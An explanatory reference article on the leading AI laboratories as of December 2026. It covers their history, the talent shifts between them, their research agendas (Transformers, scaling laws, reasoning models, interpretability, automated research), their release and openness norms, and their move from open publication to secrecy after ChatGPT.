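# Leading machine learning laboratories: research agendas, publication and release norms, and governance

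## What are the leading AI laboratories?

The leading AI laboratories are the organisations that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet) make the strongest models available to the public. Meta follows them, and several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, trail by some months. Almost all of these laboratories are companies or parts of companies, whereas university groups led the field fifteen years earlier. The laboratories control much of the field's computing power and employ many of its best-known researchers, so their decisions about what to publish and who can use their models determine much of what everyone else can study or build on.

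### From an idea to a product

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. Meta's Muse Spark is a convenient example of how a laboratory gets from an idea to a product, because Meta has released it in two different ways.

Work on a model begins with research. People try out ideas about its architecture (how its calculations fit together), data and training, usually on small models, where a failed experiment uses little computing power. Meta went further than most. The Next Web reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) that a new unit spent nine months replacing the infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines behind the company's earlier models.

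Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The version of Muse Spark in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of which are active for any one token.

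After pretraining, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Laboratories make it a better one through further training, called post-training. Some of this training uses worked examples. For Muse Spark, Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to produce training data on health. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Meta added a penalty for long reasoning, so the model learned to solve problems with fewer reasoning tokens. According to The Next Web, the company said this let Muse Spark reach its level of reasoning with less than a tenth of the computing that an earlier Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed.

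Laboratories test models for both ability and danger, and poor results on either can delay a release. Early in 2026 Meta delayed Muse Spark because it performed worse than rival models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Before publishing the weights that October, Meta also tested the model against its policy on severe risks and reported that the model met the thresholds for release.

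A laboratory can release a model by offering it in a product or by publishing its weights. In April 2026 Meta made Muse Spark available in its Meta AI app and website but did not publish the weights. In October it published the weights of a later version, 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

### Weights, APIs and two kinds of openness

Software developers use most frontier models through an API, an interface that lets them send text to a model and receive its answer. The model runs on the servers of the company that built it, so customers never hold the weights. They pay for the tokens they use. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

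Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all customers, but an older, separate model answers any request that looks like high-risk cybersecurity or biology work. Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those restrictions, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted may use it. Anthropic can tighten or loosen the restrictions at any time after release because every request passes through servers it controls.

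An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may still restrict their use. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Users can also train it further on any data they choose, and Meta cannot recall the copies. The company therefore gave this version additional safety training, though users can try to undo that training by retraining the model.

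Open-weight models can also be offered through APIs. Together AI, Groq and other hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open this way from the day of release, which suits the many customers who do not want to run their own machines. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) notes that operating such a model at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise. Customers who dislike one host can switch to another or run the model themselves, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may run it.

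Newspapers often call such models open-source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that other people can study and rebuild them. The OLMo models from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, meet this definition. Muse Spark Open does not, because outsiders cannot retrace how Meta made it, although they can run and change it. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all.

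Licences also differ between laboratories. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model with almost no conditions. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. By Lambert's account, it requires a separate agreement from hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold, calls for the label "Built with Muse", and forbids certain uses. Courts have not yet tested most such terms.

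### How companies took the lead

Around 2010 the people who knew most about neural networks worked at universities. Geoffrey Hinton had a group in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio had one in Montreal and Yann LeCun had one at New York University. Andrew Ng taught at Stanford. Much of the field still preferred other methods. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

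Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. In 2011 Andrew Ng and colleagues started Google Brain, a research team inside Google. After Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won the 2012 ImageNet competition, Google bought the small company the three had formed, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind too. Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun in 2013 to set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR). Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. It began as a non-profit, and its backers supported it partly because they worried that Google would face no serious competition in AI. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

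OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the rivalry commercial. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, two large AI groups it had kept apart for nine years, into Google DeepMind. Meta reorganised in June 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI in charge. The unit later built Muse Spark.

The Chinese laboratories are mostly younger. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, the year Alibaba released its first Qwen model. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering.

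Money for computing explains much of the shift. A graduate student could buy the hardware behind the 2012 result. In April 2026, Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects that year, up from $72 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web. Those sums overstate the price of any one model, since the same data centres also serve Meta's apps and advertising, but no university has a budget that large. Access to chips now limits some companies as well. The United States restricts chip sales to China and has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese customers. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), while DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

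The companies also hired professors. Hinton, LeCun and Ng took posts in industry within a few years of one another, though Bengio stayed in Montreal. Nando de Freitas, a professor at the University of British Columbia and then at Oxford, went to DeepMind and later to Microsoft. Zoubin Ghahramani kept a chair at Cambridge while becoming a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Researchers moved partly for the pay and partly for the computing power, since few other places could train the largest models. Each departure left a university with fewer people to teach the next generation.

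By 2026 the laboratories were recruiting from one another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2023 Google DeepMind was hiring about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, and a quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the past year had gone there. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June 2026, within a day of a co-leader of Google's Gemini models leaving for OpenAI. Public profiles miss some people, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a fall from twelve to two is too large to be explained by counting errors.

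### The laboratories in December 2026

| Laboratory | Founded | Owner | Strongest public model | Weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Independent company | Claude Fable 5.2 | None |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Company under a non-profit foundation | GPT-6.2 Astra | gpt-oss (2025), not GPT-6.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Alphabet | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemma, not Gemini |
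| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025; FAIR dates from 2013 | Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark 1.2, not Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | Older Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Independent company | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro, its best |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | 2023 (first Qwen model) | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Many Qwen models |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Its main models |
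| Z.ai | 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3, its best |

Model names date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers the next day, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In late October, Carbon had led a composite of nine benchmarks with a score of 59, ahead of Muse Wonder Full (50), Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) and Grok 4.7 (34), according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* (2026). Fable 5.2 passed them all within a few weeks.

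Which laboratory leads also depends on the measure. According to Tom's Hardware, Fable 5.2 scores 65 points on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47. The website Arena instead asks users to choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. In its general ranking for the last week of November, which the Chinese news site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon came first, Fable 5.2 came eighth, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages. Benchmarks are the better guide for comparing frontier models, because these votes measure what people like to read rather than whether a model can finish a week of engineering work.

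The table's last column divides largely by country. The leading American laboratories withhold the weights of their best models and publish those of weaker models, if any, while Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the resulting gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, had replaced Meta's model as the best American open-weight model and was 177 days behind.

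Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese laboratories' lag could reach nine months, because chips are scarce and American companies have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Many in the industry believe that Chinese developers have relied on it, though several of those developers deny this. The nine-month figure is a forecast, while Raschka measured the 93-day lag using only models available to the public. As Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a model it did not release.

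## What have the laboratories set out to research?

The leading laboratories now build similar models in similar ways, but they started from different ideas about what would produce general intelligence. DeepMind trained programs to play games. Researchers at Meta wanted machines to learn by observing the world, much as infants do. OpenAI tried several approaches before it settled on ever larger language models. Much of the method they now share began as an experiment at one laboratory, which the others copied once it had worked.

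### DeepMind: games, proteins and Gemini

DeepMind's founders focused on reinforcement learning. Games suited it because they supply a score and a program can easily play millions of them. In 2013 DeepMind's researchers used a single learning method to train programs to play several Atari video games from the screen image and the score alone. In March 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat the version that had faced Lee by 100 games to none. OpenAI also used this method, called self-play, to train a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019.

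Few problems outside games have exact rules and a clear winner. DeepMind looked for a scientific question with an equally clear test and chose protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, work on the AlphaFold program began in 2018. Self-play could not help with this problem, so the researchers trained AlphaFold on structures already determined by experiment. In 2020 its second version dominated CASP, a blind contest in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet released. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said then that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

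By July 2026 DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that most of the original authors had moved to other work within DeepMind over the previous year, including Gemini, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Before leaving for Anthropic, Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler worked in a group improving Google's coding models. The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Nolan, citing Zeki, gives a higher figure of 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, but the two counts cover different groups.

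Outside biologists were fairly calm about the break-up. Moult told Scientific American that it would do little harm because other groups had already reproduced and extended the work. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. Proteins that switch between shapes are still hard to predict, and so is the way other molecules bind to them.

The break-up matters more as evidence of DeepMind's current priorities. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science programme, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project a concrete grand challenge, but that this strategy "has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in general. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of the laboratory in August 2026, said his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, according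 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind still pursues science. Over the past year it has gained specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science, while losing them in language models, according to Zeki's data.

### Google Brain and the Transformer

Gemini and its main rivals all build on work at Google's other AI group. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, an architecture for handling sequences such as sentences. The researchers wanted to improve machine translation.

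The best translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that extra processors cannot divide the work of reading a long passage, because the network must compute its summary for each word before it can compute the summary for the next.

The Transformer connects every token directly to the others through a calculation called attention, rather than keeping a running summary. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help interpret the token, the key encodes what information the token can provide to other tokens, and the value holds the content it passes on.

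Consider the word "it" in "The dog chased the ball until it burst." The network compares the query for "it" with the key of each word by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It divides each total by the square root of the list's length, which keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose that "ball", "dog" and "until" scored 3, 1 and 0, and ignore the other words. Their weights would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network averages the three values using those weights, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "ball". In symbols, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

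Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values until the predictions improve, so nobody writes rules about pronouns. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each layer so that different ones could pick up different relationships. They also added a signal for each token's position, since attention alone ignores word order.

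The larger Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On a standard English-to-German test it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier systems. Training it took about an eighth of the computing used for Google's previous best ensemble. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. But a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which made it practical to use far more computing to train a single model. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design in 2018.

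### OpenAI and the scaling laws

OpenAI's early projects included self-play, a robot hand and language. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that several of them kept improving with more computing power, and that by about 2017 this had convinced OpenAI that computing power drives progress. The company sought much more of it than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it.

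Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on that conviction. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When they divided the computing well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power of the compute C:

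L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Small changes in loss mean more than they seem to. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the loss falls by 11% from 3.0, perplexity drops from 20 to 14.5.

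The law appealed to laboratories with money to spend because its trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, so researchers could use a series of cheap models to estimate how well a large one would perform. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which suggested that researchers did not need a cleverer design to make progress. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learned more from each token. They advised using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

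GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, tested the advice to train larger models. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had expected performance to start falling below the trend set by smaller models by about 100 billion parameters, but it did not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do this. Other laboratories then built even larger models, including DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion. The laboratories trained most of these models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

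In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on 3.2 times as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and, because it was smaller, needed less compute to run.

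Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on how Kaplan's team had scheduled its training runs. Pearce and Song (2024) found a better explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan's team had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song also excluded them and simulated Chinchilla's results at the sizes Kaplan had used, they got nearly Kaplan's answer. Changing the training schedule made little difference.

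They also corrected the formula for the loss. Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and the 2022 law includes a floor of about 1.7 to 1.8. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent near 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that part. With a floor of 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.2 would improve to about 2.07, a fall of 6%, whereas the 2020 formula predicts 11%. The 2020 formula therefore overestimates the improvement as models approach the floor.

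Laboratories no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio is about 20 and stays nearly constant with scale because the exponents for model size and data are almost equal. But the ratio minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train many models on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run.

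### Reasoning models

OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning as another use for its computing power. Pachocki writes that a project called RLSlow first made the company confident, in mid-2023, that it could scale the training of reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training makes the chains that end in correct answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the result. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. It built the series on GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

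*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to its successor o3. The team used over 400,000 processor-hours to look for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems solved rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling, whereas pretraining loss falls along a smooth power curve. The ceiling depends on the training method, and more precise arithmetic in just the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so short experiments can mislead researchers unless they fit the whole curve. With its best recipe, the team predicted the results of the second half of a 100,000-processor-hour run from the first half.

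Forecasts of this kind still have a much shorter range than those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable ones for coding and planning.

### DeepSeek and cheaper training

DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview. Its researchers had concentrated on getting more out of limited hardware, and their training method, GRPO, reflects that. It omits the second large network that reinforcement learning often uses to estimate how well the model should have done on a problem. Instead, the model answers the same problem many times, and the software scores each answer by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model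 towards the rare successes. On an easier problem with 12 right answers, each correct one scores only about +0.6.

Khatri and colleagues report that this stage took 100,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, or 3.75% of the processor-hours DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The researchers' own study started from a close variant of GRPO, as did work at Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral.

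DeepSeek saved on pretraining too. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Google researchers had developed this approach, called mixture of experts, years earlier. DeepSeek divided the network into many more parts, each of them smaller, and compressed the keys and values that attention stores. The company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Meta's Muse Spark Open now uses a similar share of its weights for each token, about 5%.

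### Meta and the case against language models

Yann LeCun set up FAIR around a different conviction, that machines should learn mostly from raw, unlabelled data. In self-supervised learning, software hides part of the data and the model learns to predict it. LeCun liked to compare intelligence to a cake, with this kind of learning as the bulk of it, labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In 2020, FAIR trained its wav2vec 2.0 model this way on 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings, and the model then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to become a usable speech recogniser.

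FAIR's most widely copied product was PyTorch, a tool it released publicly in 2017. PyTorch lets researchers write neural networks as ordinary Python programs and inspect them as they run. OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020.

Predicting the next word is a form of self-supervised learning, so GPT-3 confirmed a good part of LeCun's view. But LeCun argued that language models were a dead end. He reasoned that text describes only a fraction of what a child learns by looking and touching, that a model picking one token after another has no reliable way to plan, and that its errors should accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making an answer irretrievably wrong, a 10,000-token answer has less than one chance in 20,000 of staying right.

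Reasoning models have badly weakened that last argument, because they can notice a mistake and go back, which makes most errors recoverable. Khatri and colleagues allowed their models up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and the best recipe was projected to solve 61% of unseen mathematics problems. The argument about the physical world has held up better. FAIR's alternative trains a model to predict an abstract description of what happens next in a video, rather than every pixel. In 2025 its V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple pick-and-place movements in unfamiliar rooms. That is impressively little robot data, but the system is still a long way from a general assistant.

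Meta still chose to compete on language models. In October 2025, four months after setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs, it cut about 600 jobs across its AI groups, including FAIR, but spared the team building its next frontier model. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company to pursue his own research programme.

### Anthropic: scaling and safety together

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, helped found Anthropic the following year. They expected scaling to continue and argued that safety researchers would need their own frontier models to study, since the most serious problems might appear only in the strongest systems. Critics reply that another competitor speeds up the race to build such systems.

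Anthropic's most distinctive research is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In May 2024 they reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

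OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar work. DeepMind's team became less enthusiastic about the technique in 2025, after finding that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests. No laboratory can yet predict a model's general behavior from its internals.

Another Anthropic idea has spread further. In 2022 its researchers wrote a list of principles, a "constitution", and had a model judge answers against them, which replaced much of the human labelling of harmful answers. Pachocki describes AI judgement against a specification or constitution as a core part of how companies now build assistants, but calls it brittle because it depends on a model applying its training to situations it has never met.

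### Automating the research itself

By 2026 these programmes had largely converged on Transformer-based agents that can use a computer. The laboratories increasingly want those agents to do AI research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* reports that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate more of the cycle of experiments.

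OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November and estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks on their own.

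| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000.

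OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, according to the news site Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Faster work on single tasks also does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because computing is limited and the steps that agents cannot do take up a growing share of researchers' time.

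Infobae also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. He says that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. This counts against those forecasts more than against METR's estimate, which concerns how fast models are improving, not how long they can work unaided.

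People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One recalled that their idea began to work properly only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

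## Why did company laboratories publish openly, and why do they now publish less?

Until about 2023 the laboratories could copy one another's methods because they published most of them. Google described the Transformer in a public paper, and a year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model. Companies in most industries would keep such a design secret. Google, Facebook and their rivals published because it helped them hire, and because for most of the 2010s it put them at little competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage has been considerably greater since the release of ChatGPT.

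### Why companies gave research away

The companies wanted to hire academics, whose careers depend on published papers. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that they offered recruits higher pay and promised that they could keep publishing. Continuing to publish also preserved the option of returning to a university. Even Apple, which is known for its secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its researchers would start to publish. Its new director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, made the announcement at one of the field's main conferences.

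Companies also had a reason to publish quickly. Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences, which accept or reject a paper within a few months, whereas a journal can take a year or more. Many researchers also post their papers as soon as they finish them on arXiv, a free website for manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed. The first group to post a result usually gets the credit, so a company that held back a good idea for a year risked another group publishing it first.

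Companies also benefited from sharing their tools. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Outsiders found bugs and added features, and new graduates arrived already knowing how to use the company's software. Google had earlier learned that it could publish a method and keep most of its advantage. In 2004 two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, published MapReduce, a method for spreading one calculation over thousands of unreliable machines. Programmers elsewhere wrote a free version, but few of them had thousands of machines to run it on.

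Company laboratories published openly mainly because their results were not yet products. Google earned its money from advertising, and a program that wrote fluent but unreliable text did not obviously help that business. A Google spokesman later defended the company's caution about chatbots by pointing to the gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version of its chatbot LaMDA in a test app. It had not released the full version by January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

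### The reversal

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 papers since 2019, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Researchers could now publish a finding only after Google had had a chance to use it in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* adds that Google was partly reacting to concerns that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google also changed how it evaluated new products so that it could launch them sooner.

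OpenAI disclosed even less a month later. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains exam results, benchmark scores and a long discussion of risks, but very little about how the company built the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model, that its training data included public and licensed material, and that its later training used people's ratings of its answers. The company left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, how it built the dataset and the details of the training method. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size and the mix of sources in its training data.

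The report even contains a scaling law that outsiders could not fully use. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In the equation L = aC^b + c, L is the loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, and the prediction proved accurate. But the company plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which put GPT-4 at 1. Rescaling compute changes a but not b. A reader could therefore estimate from the plot how steeply the loss fell, but not how much compute OpenAI had bought, which a rival would want to know when planning its own budget.

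In the report, OpenAI attributed the omissions to competition and to the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the secrecy was mainly competitive and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. He also told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely. Companies also had a legal reason for caution, since listing their training data makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had written 98 pages and disclosed "*nothing*" about the contents of the training set.

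Google's 2023 rule let researchers publish a finding once Google had used it in a product. The rule makes sense only as a competitive measure, because a dangerous finding would be no safer to publish at that point.

By early 2024 most of the industry had become secretive, with Meta the main exception. Albergotti reported that employees at the top companies said their employers wanted them to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company about plans to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but withhold capabilities findings for competitive reasons.

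In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, now had to wait six months. In the reply Nolan recounts, DeepMind did not dispute the embargo, but said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

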